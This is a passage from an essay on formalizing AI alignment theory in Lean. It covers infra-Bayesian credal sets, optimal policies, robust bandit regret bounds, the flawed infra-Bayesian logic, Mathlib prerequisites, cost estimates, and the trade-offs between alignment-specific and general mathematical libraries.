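    cases L x <;> simp
  simp only [AMeasure.eval, AMeasure.update, h, Finset.sum_add_distrib]
  ring
```

`L` marks the outcomes that are still possible, and `g` gives the payoffs on the others. The theorem doesn't need masses and offsets to be nonnegative, so those conditions are left out. Taking the minimum over all pairs gives the same equation for lower expectations.

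Rescaling divides by the difference between the value of a guaranteed $1 and the value of nothing. Division by 0 returns 0 in Lean, which would make every bet worthless, so the formal definition has to exclude observations that make the difference 0.

### Optimal policies over infinite histories

A policy tells the agent what to do after every possible history, and an infra-Bayesian agent wants the policy with the best guaranteed reward. A best policy may not exist. Suppose an agent gets 1 − 1/n for pressing a button on day n and nothing if it never presses it. Waiting another day is always better, so there is no best policy. The reward is discontinuous because it approaches 1 as the agent presses later and later, but is 0 if the agent never presses.

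If the reward is continuous and there are finitely many actions and observations, a best policy does exist. The published proof for credal sets treats a hypothesis as a map from policies to credal sets over infinite histories, and proves this map continuous. It needs two distances:

- The Kantorovich–Rubinstein metric measures how far apart two distributions are. It is the largest difference between their expected values for any function that changes by at most 1 per unit of distance. If heads and tails are a distance 1 apart, coins with chances 0.4 and 0.7 are 0.3 apart.
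- The Hausdorff distance between two sets is the furthest that any point of either set is from the other set. The distance between the intervals from 0.4 to 0.7 and from 0.5 to 0.6 is 0.1.

A formalizer who only wants to prove that a best policy exists can avoid both. In a fixed environment, two policies that agree for the first T days produce the same distribution over those days, and for large T a continuous reward hardly depends on later days. The expected reward in that environment is therefore continuous in the policy.

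The guaranteed reward is the infimum of these continuous functions, one for each environment the hypothesis allows. Such an infimum can jump up at a limit but can't drop. Now take a sequence of policies whose guarantees approach the best possible value. The space of policies is compact, so some subsequence converges to a policy, and that policy's guarantee is at least as good. In Lean, the core of the argument is:

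```lean
theorem exists_best {Policy Env : Type} [TopologicalSpace Policy]
    [CompactSpace Policy] [Nonempty Policy] [Nonempty Env]
    (value : Env → Policy → ℝ) (cont : ∀ e, Continuous (value e))
    (pos : ∀ e p, 0 ≤ value e p) :
    ∃ best, ∀ p, (⨅ e, value e p) ≤ (⨅ e, value e best) := sorry
```

The theorem is true without the hypothesis `pos`, but dropping it would allow policies to be misranked. Lean defines the infimum of a set of real numbers with no lower bound as 0, so without `pos`, a policy with unlimited possible losses would rank above one that always loses exactly $1.

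Learning theorems need similar care with limits. A policy fails to learn a hypothesis if its average regret doesn't tend to 0. The regret may then have no limit at all, for example if it swings between 0 and 0.1 forever. A proof that assumes a nonzero limit misses this case. The fix is to consider only the times when the regret is above some fixed positive number.

### A regret bound

Kosoy and Pathak study robust bandits whose arms and outcomes are points in two balls. The reward is linear, and a hypothesis is a set of linear equations that relate the arm to the average outcome. For example, a hypothesis might fix the first coordinate of the average outcome and leave the second to the environment. A further condition keeps the solutions of these equations from being nearly tangent to the ball of outcomes.

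The simpler learner plays each arm for a block of n rounds and averages the outcomes. It keeps an ellipsoid representing the combinations of arm and average outcome it has found to be possible. At the start of each block, it picks the arm with the best worst-case reward according to the ellipsoid. If the block's average outcome falls outside the ellipsoid, the learner enlarges the ellipsoid to include it.

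If a block's average outcome falls inside the ellipsoid, the learner did nearly as well as promised, and its regret for the block is at most about √n, because averaging n outcomes leaves an error of about 1/√n per round. If the average falls outside, the regret may be as high as about n. This happens rarely, because the ellipsoid is then enlarged, which more than doubles the determinant of the matrix that defines it, and the determinant can double at most about log n times. Up to logarithmic factors, the total regret over T rounds is n + T/√n, which is smallest when n is about T^(2/3).

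With one-dimensional arms and outcomes and blocks of 10,000 rounds, the determinant argument allows 57 enlargements. These could take up 570,000 of a million rounds, so the constants make the bound very weak at that horizon.

The better learner ends a block as soon as the evidence against its current ellipsoid is strong enough. Its regret is about √T, and no learner can improve on that by more than logarithmic factors. Kosoy and Pathak report that GPT-6 Astra found this improvement after they gave it their notes.

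I would formalize the √T regret bound directly but leave out the proof that the learner runs in polynomial time. That proof uses Sion's minimax theorem, which gives conditions for swapping a maximum and a minimum, to turn the choice of arm into a single maximization. It then applies Daniel Bienstock's algorithm for quadratic optimization. The regret proof needs neither result if we assume the learner finds a good arm.

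Appel and Kosoy prove regret bounds for a much wider class of problems, including reinforcement learning with finitely many states. Their learner predicts outcomes with an algorithm that imitates a prediction market, so a formalization might share some ideas with logical induction. But the proof is a poor first target because it involves several new measures of how hard a problem is.

### What Mathlib supplies

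| Mathematics | Where the theory uses it | Position for a first project |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distributions over infinite histories | Optimal policies | In Mathlib |
| Markov kernels | Policies, environments and bandits | In Mathlib |
| Weak convergence | Credal sets over infinite spaces | In Mathlib |
| Hausdorff distance | Continuity of hypotheses | In Mathlib, but avoidable |
| Kantorovich–Rubinstein metric | Continuity of hypotheses | Avoidable |
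| Convex duality | Recovering a set from its lower expectations | Separation theorem in Mathlib |
| Sion's minimax theorem | Running time of the bandit learner | Avoidable |

Anyone who wants to formalize the full theory should search Mathlib and its open pull requests for the Kantorovich–Rubinstein metric and Sion's theorem before estimating how much work it will take.

The first row used to be a serious obstacle. A policy and an environment determine the distribution of each day's events given the past, but a formalizer also needs a single distribution over infinite histories that agrees with all of these. The Ionescu-Tulcea theorem guarantees that one exists, and *A Formalization of the Ionescu-Tulcea Theorem in Mathlib* (Marion, 2025) describes the Lean proof. A formalizer can apply the theorem once for each environment that a hypothesis allows.

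Much of Marion's work went into handling types. Mathematicians treat ((x, y), z) and (x, (y, z)) as the same triple, but they have different types in Lean, so composing random steps in a different order gives a result of a different type. Marion solved this by describing every step as a random map from histories up to day a to histories up to day b. An infra-Bayesian project can reuse these maps.

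The maps are Markov kernels, which measurably assign a probability distribution to each input. Degenne counts about 10,000 lines of Mathlib on kernels and the disintegration theorem, which splits a joint distribution into the distribution of one variable and the conditional distribution of the other. With finitely many actions and observations, there are finitely many histories of each length, so measurability is automatic.

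Arms and outcomes are continuous in the regret bound, so the proof must show that the learner's choice of arm is measurable. "Pick an arm with the highest score" doesn't settle ties, and a badly chosen rule for ties may not be measurable. The formalizer can instead fix a countable list of arms that comes arbitrarily close to every arm, and have the learner pick the first one whose score is within 1/T of the highest. This adds at most 1 to the total regret over T rounds.

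The disintegration theorem doesn't carry over to credal sets. Suppose either the first coin has a 0.4 chance of heads and the second always lands heads, or the first has a 0.7 chance of heads and the second always lands tails. The credal set contains these two possibilities and their mixtures. Splitting it into beliefs about the first coin and beliefs about the second given the first loses the link between them. Recombining them would allow the first coin to have a 0.4 chance of heads while the second always lands tails, which the original set excludes.

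### Which version to start from

The original sequence of posts introduces general infradistributions early and builds the decision theory on them. A newer sequence, *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, reviews ordinary reinforcement learning, then develops policies, regret and learning for credal sets alone. Only its fifth part goes beyond credal sets, using measures with a total other than 1 for situations such as Newcomb's problem, where the environment has predicted the agent's policy.

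A Lean project should follow the newer order. Credal sets have settled definitions that economists and statisticians also use, so reviewers are easier to find. The finite theorem about a-measures can be added without the rest of the general theory.

The two sequences use different conventions. The newer one minimizes the worst expected loss, while the bandit papers maximize the worst expected reward. A project should choose one convention and translate between them by proving that the largest expected value of 1 − f is 1 minus the lower expectation of f. For the bet on heads, the lowest chance of winning is 0.4, so the highest chance of losing is 0.6.

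The fourth part of the newer sequence contains a good target that the general theory doesn't need. In an ordinary Markov decision process, an action leads to a random next state with known probabilities. In the robust version, each state s and action a has a credal set K(s, a) of possible distributions. If each day's rewards count γ times as much as those of the day before, the best guaranteed value satisfies

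> V(s) = max over a of min over p in K(s, a) of Σ p(s′) · (r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)).

Applying the right-hand side to two different guesses for V multiplies the distance between them by at most γ. When γ is less than 1, Banach's fixed-point theorem, which is in Mathlib, shows that the equation has exactly one solution. For a daily $1 bet on the coin with γ = 0.9, the equation is V = 0.4 + 0.9V, so V is $4. A policy that always picks a maximizing action for the current state is optimal. Reservoir's *Basic Probability Formalization in Lean* lists a package that proves a similar result for ordinary decision processes, which a project could adapt.

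### A logic without models

Infra-Bayesian logic shows the risk of formalizing a theory too early. Kosoy proposed it as a language for writing hypotheses, so that an agent could give more weight to those with shorter descriptions. A predicate is a convex set of measures with total mass at most 1. "And" is the intersection of two such sets, and "or" is the convex hull of their union. The proposal required every operation to be a continuous map between compact spaces.

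Intersection, which joins claims with "and", isn't continuous on infinite spaces. Consider the claims "the number is 0" and "the number is 1/n". Joining them gives a contradiction for every n. As n grows, the second claim approaches "the number is 0". Joining the first claim with that limit gives "the number is 0", which isn't a contradiction.

The logic also has predicates about predicates, so restricting it to finite objects doesn't help. Even the predicates on a single point form an interval, so every model contains an infinite space on which "and" has to be continuous. The original definition therefore had no models. A sentence follows from a theory if it holds in all the theory's models, so every sentence would have followed from every theory. Lean would have accepted the definition and vacuous theorems about it.

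Kosoy noticed the discontinuity and expected it to be fixable. Researchers tried several other categories of spaces and found none that supports all the operations. A first-order version on finite sets works and covers their examples.

Writing the definition in Lean and trying to construct one model would probably have exposed the flaw within days. A large library built on the definition would have been wasted, because each new category changes what a model is. The logic may not be necessary for its original purpose. A hypothesis could instead be a program that consults an unspecified oracle, with one possible environment for each way the oracle might answer.

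### A Lean proof from the same research programme

In November 2026 Matthias Mayer, who works at the same laboratory as Kosoy, published *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss*, with a Lean proof that also covers one of Kosoy's lemmas. The paper compares two ways to describe a repetitive sequence of letters. One interleaves shorter sequences, so that abc, AB and 1234 become aA1bB2c. The other copies letters from evenly spaced positions to later ones.

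Kosoy proved that for a sequence of length n, the shortest description by copying is at most about n^(1/3) times as long as the shortest by interleaving, and asked whether this factor was the best possible. Mayer proved that the best possible exponent is ¼, which lowers the factor for a sequence of a trillion letters from about 10,000 to about 1,000. Kosoy's formalized lemma shows that the shortest description by copying is never longer than the shortest by a restricted kind of interleaving.

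The paper belongs to Kosoy's wider programme to find fast learning algorithms with provable guarantees. A fast predictor by Kosoy makes few mistakes on sequences that have short descriptions by copying, and Mayer's result limits what this implies for interleaving. But the paper doesn't use credal sets, so it doesn't mechanize any of infra-Bayesianism itself.

AI agents found the proofs and wrote the Lean code, and Mayer checked the main definitions and statements. Three of the four full AI audits of the paper still found errors, which the project corrected. The definitions involve only finite sequences and whole numbers, which made the paper much easier to formalize in Lean than the general theory of infradistributions.

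### Rough costs

Each row includes only work not already counted above it. The last two estimates could be wrong by a factor of three.

| Target | Prerequisites | Definitions | Proof | Review | Total | Reuse + relevance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finite credal sets and the update rule | 0 | 10 | 12 | 8 | 30 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| Robust decision processes | 5 | 10 | 25 | 10 | 50 | 2 + 1 = 3 |
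| Optimal policies over infinite histories | 5 | 15 | 20 | 15 | 55 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| √T regret bound, without running time | 25 | 20 | 80 | 25 | 150 | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| General infradistributions | 60 | 60 | 150 | 80 | 350 | 1 + 1 = 2 |

The first two rows together score 5 points per 100 hours, more than the existence theorems for logical inductors and reflective oracles. Robust decision processes score 2 for reuse because the existing package for ordinary decision processes could import them. The regret bound also scores 2 because a library for statistical learning theory could use its special case, ordinary linear bandits.

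The general theory scores 0.6. If proofs took a tenth of the time, it would score 0.9 and still come last, because definitions and review alone would take 140 hours.

### Regret bounds as safety guarantees

Kosoy and Pathak argue that alignment is fundamentally a learning problem. AI systems have to act for users whose goals they know only in part, among other agents they can't fully predict. A regret bound that holds under these conditions would guarantee good behavior without the need to test every situation. They call their result a small step towards such a guarantee.

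The programme still lacks fast learners for realistic problems. Kosoy and Pathak show that finding a good arm is NP-hard, even for someone who knows the true hypothesis, if the outcomes form a simplex instead of a ball or the arms form a general polytope. They also give an example in which someone who knows the hypothesis can easily find the best arm, but learning is hard. For reinforcement learning with finitely many states, Appel and Kosoy leave open whether any polynomial-time learner achieves regret of order √T. Formalizing the known bounds would help here only if someone changed the assumptions in Lean to see which lemmas fail.

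Experiments are at an early stage. Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first proof-of-concept infra-Bayesian agent for reinforcement learning. It had lower worst-case regret than classical agents in a test with unknown probabilities, and it chose the best strategy in Newcomb's problem. These problems were small, with finitely many outcomes and no changing state.

A critic could object that the theory only moves the original difficulty, since its guarantee still requires a true hypothesis, even if an incomplete one. The hypothesis "anything can happen" is always true, but it guarantees only the lowest possible reward. Useful guarantees need hypotheses that are both true and informative, and the theorems don't show how to find them for the real world.

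Regret is also a weak measure of safety. Over a million rounds, a regret of √T allows 1,000 rounds of complete failure, even if all the constants are 1. This may be tolerable in a bandit, where every round starts afresh, but not if one mistake can do permanent damage. The reward function is given in advance, so low regret doesn't show that the function captures what people want.

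## Alignment theory or general mathematical libraries?

Someone with a few hundred hours for formalization could spend them on alignment theorems or on the general mathematics those theorems use. The argument for general mathematics is that alignment theories share many of the prerequisites that have not yet been formalized, people in other fields need the same mathematics, and entropy and Brouwer's theorem will remain useful even if researchers abandon a particular theory of agents. The argument for alignment theorems is that companies and volunteers already formalize general mathematics on a huge scale, so a few hundred more hours would change little, while nobody outside the field is going to define a logical inductor or an infradistribution.

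### How much a general library would save

The theories share prerequisites mostly in pairs, so no single missing piece of mathematics would help most of them. Logical induction and reflective oracles both require Brouwer's theorem, natural latents and condensation require lemmas about finite entropy, and tiling agents and bounded FairBots require Foundation.

The rough estimates for the 24 targets described so far add up to about 2,800 hours. The last two columns show what happens if proofs and prerequisites take a tenth of the time.

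| Kind of work | Hours | Share | Hours with cheaper proofs | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missing prerequisites | 490 | 17% | 49 | 4% |
| Definitions and review | 946 | 34% | 946 | 84% |
| Proof steps | 1,366 | 49% | 137 | 12% |

If somebody else supplied every missing prerequisite, the total would fall by only about a sixth. Four large targets account for 300 of the 490 hours: the limit-computable oracle, the grain of truth results, polynomial time for logical induction, and general infradistributions. Each scores less than 2 points per 100 hours.

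These figures understate how much work existing libraries have already saved. Each estimate starts from what Mathlib and Foundation contain and follows a route that avoids missing theory where possible. Duclaux and colleagues could finish in two months because they built on Foundation. But we can't infer from past savings whether the next few hundred hours of library work would save as much.

### Shared code in economics

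The closest test of the second premise comes from economics and computation, which, like alignment theory, is a small applied field with many definitions of its own. Nikhil Garg built *EconCSLib* by having AI agents formalize one research paper at a time. Each paper has its own folder, which keeps the original notation and numbering. When an agent judges that other papers will need a lemma, it moves the lemma into a shared layer.

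The shared layer has about 146,000 lines. Of the 24 papers, 14 use its probability files and only three use its auction files. David Gale and Lloyd Shapley's 1962 paper on stable marriages took only 388 lines in its own folder, because the shared layer already covered most of matching theory. Two papers, on college admissions and taxi pricing, took more than 125,000 lines each, much of it to define equilibria with continuous probability.

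Agents finished 20 of the papers. Four are incomplete because no available library has the mathematics they need:

- Papers on combinatorial auctions and on the fair division of goods need results from complexity theory.
- A paper on how often residents report problems to their city needs Poisson processes and stopping times.
- A paper on voting over continuous choices needs a proof that a stochastic subgradient method converges.

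When a prerequisite is missing, Garg can wait for another library, assume the result, build it, or find a proof that avoids it. Garg assumed the complexity results for the auction and fair-division papers. Logical induction's polynomial-time traders also need complexity theory, which supports the premise that other fields want the same mathematics in this case.

The papers' own folders still contain about 986,000 lines of code, nearly seven times as many as the shared layer. By July 2026, people had reviewed only 10 of the papers' 865 definitions and statements. Unreviewed definitions are especially risky in a shared layer, because a mistake in the definition of a convex function, for example, would affect every paper that uses it.

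### Who already builds general mathematics

*Is Autoformalization needed?* (Myers, December 2024) estimated that Mathlib would have to grow to 10 or 100 times its size to contain most of what current research depends on. AI-written libraries have since grown quickly. The largest is Tau Ceti, which the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative launched in July 2026. People write its roadmaps, which describe what to formalize, and AI agents write and review all the code. By November it had 6.5 million lines, nearly three times as many as Mathlib.

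In *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale*, Rammal, Patel and colleagues (2026) had AI agents formalize 26 textbooks, at about a week per book. The resulting library, ATLAS, covers 71% of the books' 4,007 statements. The agents completed 68 of 72 statements in functional analysis, 84 of 100 in probability and 84 of 118 in the theory of computation. They tended to get stuck where a statement needed theory that neither Mathlib nor the textbook develops. Sometimes they gave a difficult object, such as a manifold, an oversimplified definition, which other statements then used.

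General formalization also has wealthy supporters. Lean FRO's *About* reports that Alex Gerko gave $10 million in July 2025, half to start the Mathlib Initiative and half to the Lean FRO. The AI company Harmonic donated in February 2026, and Amazon made the organization's largest single donation in July 2026. Other supporters include the Sloan and Simons foundations. Renaissance Philanthropy's *Document-Level Autoformalization* describes a separate project to translate whole mathematical documents into Lean.

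Money for formalizing alignment theory is harder to trace. The Manifund proposal's smallest budget was $3,200 a month, and Google DeepMind formalized its own debate protocol. These examples don't show how much is spent in total, because a grant for alignment theory could pay for Lean work without mentioning it. But they are consistent with the claim that the field is small enough for one more person to make a difference.

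The same may be true of a particular theorem in general mathematics, but not of general mathematics as a whole. According to Lean FRO, Tau Ceti's current themes include universal covers, reductive algebraic groups and partial differential equations. Work on differential equations may well produce Schauder's fixed-point theorem, but none of the listed themes suggests work on Kakutani's theorem, which Mathlib lacks, or on entropy.

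An alignment researcher who wants these results could write a Tau Ceti roadmap for them. Roadmaps are mostly ordinary prose with a little Lean, and outsiders can submit them. Contributors normally have to pay for the AI that writes the code, but describing the mathematics should take far less human time than formalizing it. It makes sense to search the existing AI-written libraries before writing a roadmap.

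### Can other people use AI-written proofs?

More code helps other people only if they can build on it. Yan and colleagues give an example of an AI-written Lean proof that is hard to reuse. It proves an improved bound for error-correcting codes and is too long for anyone to read line by line.

*Lean Census* (Asher and Pellegrino, 2026) measured how reusable code differs between libraries. The table shows some of the results for five libraries. People review Mathlib and the computer science library CSLib line by line, and AI systems wrote the other three. CSLib Frontier covers the same subject as CSLib and builds on it.

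| Library | Written by | Facts proved inside a longer proof, per theorem | Text in items used exactly once | Items marked private |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathlib | People | 0.21 | 31% | 1% |
| CSLib | People | 0.31 | 36% | 4% |
| Tau Ceti | AI | 0.89 | 42% | 14% |
| CSLib Frontier | AI | 1.61 | 51% | 19% |
| ATLAS | AI | 3.22 | 61% | 37% |

Other proofs can't cite a fact that appears only inside a longer proof, and other files can't use a private item. On these measures, AI-written code is clearly less convenient to build on.

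AI may not be the only cause. Mathlib's community also keeps an archive of one-off proofs, and the archive's theorems have as many facts inside their proofs as Tau Ceti's. Proofs written to reach a single goal may contain this many facts whoever writes them. But only 3% of the archive's items are private, so having a single goal doesn't explain the difference in private items. Asher and Pellegrino also didn't control for subject, and haven't tested whether their measures improve when someone reorganizes a library well.

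Specific instructions help agents write general code. The expert who reviewed the vanishing theorem asked the agents for a set of basic lemmas about the dimension of a topological space, and Ilin and Nugent judged the result close to Mathlib's standard. When the expert asked for the same for sheaf cohomology, which is much more complicated, the agents added a new lemma whenever a proof needed one and ended up with almost 800 lines. A person would have started by picking out the few properties that matter. Good general code therefore requires the same scarce expert time as good alignment definitions.

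### Getting code into Mathlib

Mathlib avoids these problems by having people review everything. As of June 2026, the Lean community's *How to contribute to mathlib* allowed AI-written code if contributors said which tools they had used, understood all the code and could vouch for it. The guide also warned that, as of March, AI-written code "fails to meet that bar by a large margin". It told people who didn't want to learn Lean not to contribute, because reviewing their code would take the maintainers more effort than the code was worth.

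The guide also suggests that anyone who wants to add a new theory ask whether mathematics departments teach or study the material and whether it interests Mathlib's maintainers. Entropy and fixed-point theorems would probably qualify. The guide recommends a separate repository for projects that don't, which would probably include tiling agents.

Few people are available to review new Mathlib code. In *Scaling mathlib*, Rothgang (2025) counted 28 maintainers and 49 reviewers as of January 2025. *MathlibPR* (2026) describes the review queue as the main limit on Mathlib's growth, with about 300 contributions waiting and a median wait of around two weeks. Some wait much longer. According to the Lean community's *The mathlib review queue* (2026), by 13 May some basic facts about the exponential distribution had been in review for 32 days, and a 360-line contribution on polygons for 78 days, although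 its author had edited all the AI-written parts by hand.

People have proposed two ways to reduce the pressure. thequantummilkman, in *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance*, discusses a plan called "merely true", which would send AI-written contributions to a separate library. Morrison (2026), in *botbaki*, points to a tool that uses AI to review contributions to Mathlib. With either approach, people would still have to decide how Mathlib should define things.

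Submitting more AI-written proofs to Mathlib would therefore mostly lengthen the review queue. Anyone can review contributions, so an alignment researcher who knows Lean and probability would probably do more good by reviewing.

### Definitions that nobody else will write

Tau Ceti leaves recent research to other projects, and Mathlib is unlikely to accept most alignment theories. Most people who have formalized alignment results so far also work on the theories. For example, one of the developers of natural latents posted the Lean proof about stochastic latents, and Mayer works at the same laboratory as Kosoy. The premise that outsiders won't write these definitions seems right. An AI system could draft them, but someone who knows the theory would still have to check them.

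Xiaohui Bei and colleagues run a separate project, also called EconCSLib, in which an expert in Lean and economics writes the main definitions and statements, and AI helps with the proofs. This is slower than Garg's method, but other people can trust the definitions, and Garg hopes to use some of them. An alignment library could work the same way, with a small set of carefully reviewed definitions for policies, environments and markets. It could take its general mathematics from Mathlib or Tau Ceti.

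The risk that researchers will abandon a theory is still serious, as the failure of infra-Bayesian logic's original definition shows. But this is mainly an argument against large projects. A few pages of definitions and test lemmas take little work, and writing them may reveal that a theory doesn't work. Formalizers can also state lemmas in general terms, so that the entropy calculation for natural latents, for example, would remain useful even if researchers abandoned natural latents.

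The premise about users in other fields is the strongest of the three for general libraries, but it also weakens the conclusion, because those users have their own reasons to build what they need. I would spend most of the hours writing and reviewing alignment definitions, and build general mathematics only when a chosen target needs it and nobody else is close to finishing it.

### Waiting for cheaper proofs

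A third option is to wait, since AI keeps reducing the work needed to write proofs. Lean FRO has already changed its plans for a similar reason. It now plans six months ahead instead of a year, and it has decided not to invest in a debugger because AI agents make debuggers less valuable every month.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that two targets would each take 360 hours today. The first needs 60 hours for definitions and review and 300 hours for proofs and prerequisites. The second needs 200 hours for definitions and review and 160 hours for proofs and prerequisites. Suppose also that the time needed for proofs and prerequisites halves each year, while the time for definitions and review stays the same.

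Each result is worth 600 hours of work to the people who would use it. Every year there is some chance that a result stops mattering, because researchers have abandoned the theory or somebody has already made the decision it was meant to inform. If that happens during the wait, the project never starts and nobody spends any hours on it. The table gives the expected value of each choice in hours, after subtracting the hours spent.

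| Target | Chance per year that the result stops mattering | Start now | Wait one year | Wait two years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mostly proof | 10% | 240 | 351 | 377 |
| Mostly proof | 30% | 240 | 273 | 228 |
| Mostly proof | 50% | 240 | 195 | 116 |
| Mostly definitions | 10% | 240 | 288 | 292 |
| Mostly definitions | 30% | 240 | 224 | 176 |
| Mostly definitions | 50% | 240 | 160 | 90 |

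For example, after a year the first target takes 60 + 150 = 210 hours, which leaves a gain of 390. If there is a 70% chance that the result still matters, the expected value is 273.

Waiting a year beats starting now only if the yearly chance that the result stops mattering is below 38% for the proof target and below 25% for the definitions target. It is therefore better to wait on both targets if the chance is 10%, and to start both now if it is 50%. At 30%, which is about an even chance over two years, it is better to start on the definitions target now and leave the proof target for a year.

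A fixed deadline is simpler to deal with. If people need the result in 12 months and the work takes six, waiting a year to start makes the result worthless, however easy the proof becomes.

A formalizer can also write the definitions now and leave the proof for later. For the proof target at 30%, this has an expected value of 255 hours, 18 less than waiting to do both, because the 60 hours spent on definitions are wasted if the result stops mattering. It is still better if having the definitions a year early saves other people more than 18 hours.

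The table leaves out any benefit from using the finished theorem during the first year. For the proof target at 10%, starting now is better than waiting a year only if that benefit exceeds 111 hours. The table also leaves out any time that AI might save on definitions and review. Newer models translate statements more accurately, so waiting may be somewhat better than the table shows.

Another reason to wait for general mathematics is that someone else may formalize it. Brouwer's theorem, for example, already has an open pull request in Mathlib. Alignment researchers will probably have to define infradistributions themselves.

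### Understanding or certainty

Quinn Dougherty, who writes about formal verification and AI safety, doubts that proof assistants will help researchers in agent foundations, the study of idealized agents, make progress or teach. In Dougherty's view, these researchers care more about understanding a proof than about being certain it is correct. Someone who understands a proof can tell a harmless slip from a serious mistake, but using a proof assistant doesn't give people that ability. Dividing a million-line proof among 1,000 experts wouldn't give people this kind of understanding, and Dougherty expects it would only double or triple their confidence in the result.

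Dougherty imagines an alien sending a one-gigabyte formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and argues that running the file through a proof assistant wouldn't oblige anyone to believe the theorem. Alpöge's Lean proof was a real case of this kind, but experts had already vetted the statement, so there was little room for doubt once the proof passed its checks. Dougherty was therefore too pessimistic about certainty, at least for theorems whose statements experts have already examined, though few alignment theorems are in that group.

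The point about understanding has held up better. The first Lean proof about stochastic natural latents did little to explain the result, and even Tau Ceti leaves clarity and understanding to human-written libraries.

Dougherty also worries about a future in which AI systems do the alignment research and give people only the formal proofs. People could then gradually lose control by relying on processes they don't understand. This could happen even if the proof assistant never made a mistake, so better proof checking doesn't address the worry.

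One reply is that formalization finds errors people have missed. Garg's agents found no fatal mistakes in published economics papers, but found several small ones. One bound was missing a factor of 2, and a strict inequality held only if certain probabilities were neither 0 nor 1. Some theorems were true but had incorrect proofs. Such errors rarely change what anyone believes about a theory, so on their own they are a weak reason to formalize alignment work.

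New results are a better reason. The Lean proof about natural latents established a claim whose paper proof had failed, and Duclaux and colleagues settled an open question about two programs that search for proofs. Both advances depended on people who understood the theory and chose the right definitions, so they don't show that proofs alone would be enough.

Writing definitions can also improve understanding directly. To formalize a reflective oracle, someone has to decide what happens when a program never halts, which a paper can easily skip. The benefit disappears if an AI system makes the decision and nobody reads it.

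Dougherty's objection therefore applies most strongly to general libraries. Nobody doubts Brouwer's theorem, and an alignment researcher would learn almost nothing about agents from a formal proof of it. The proof's value to alignment depends entirely on the theorems people later prove with it.
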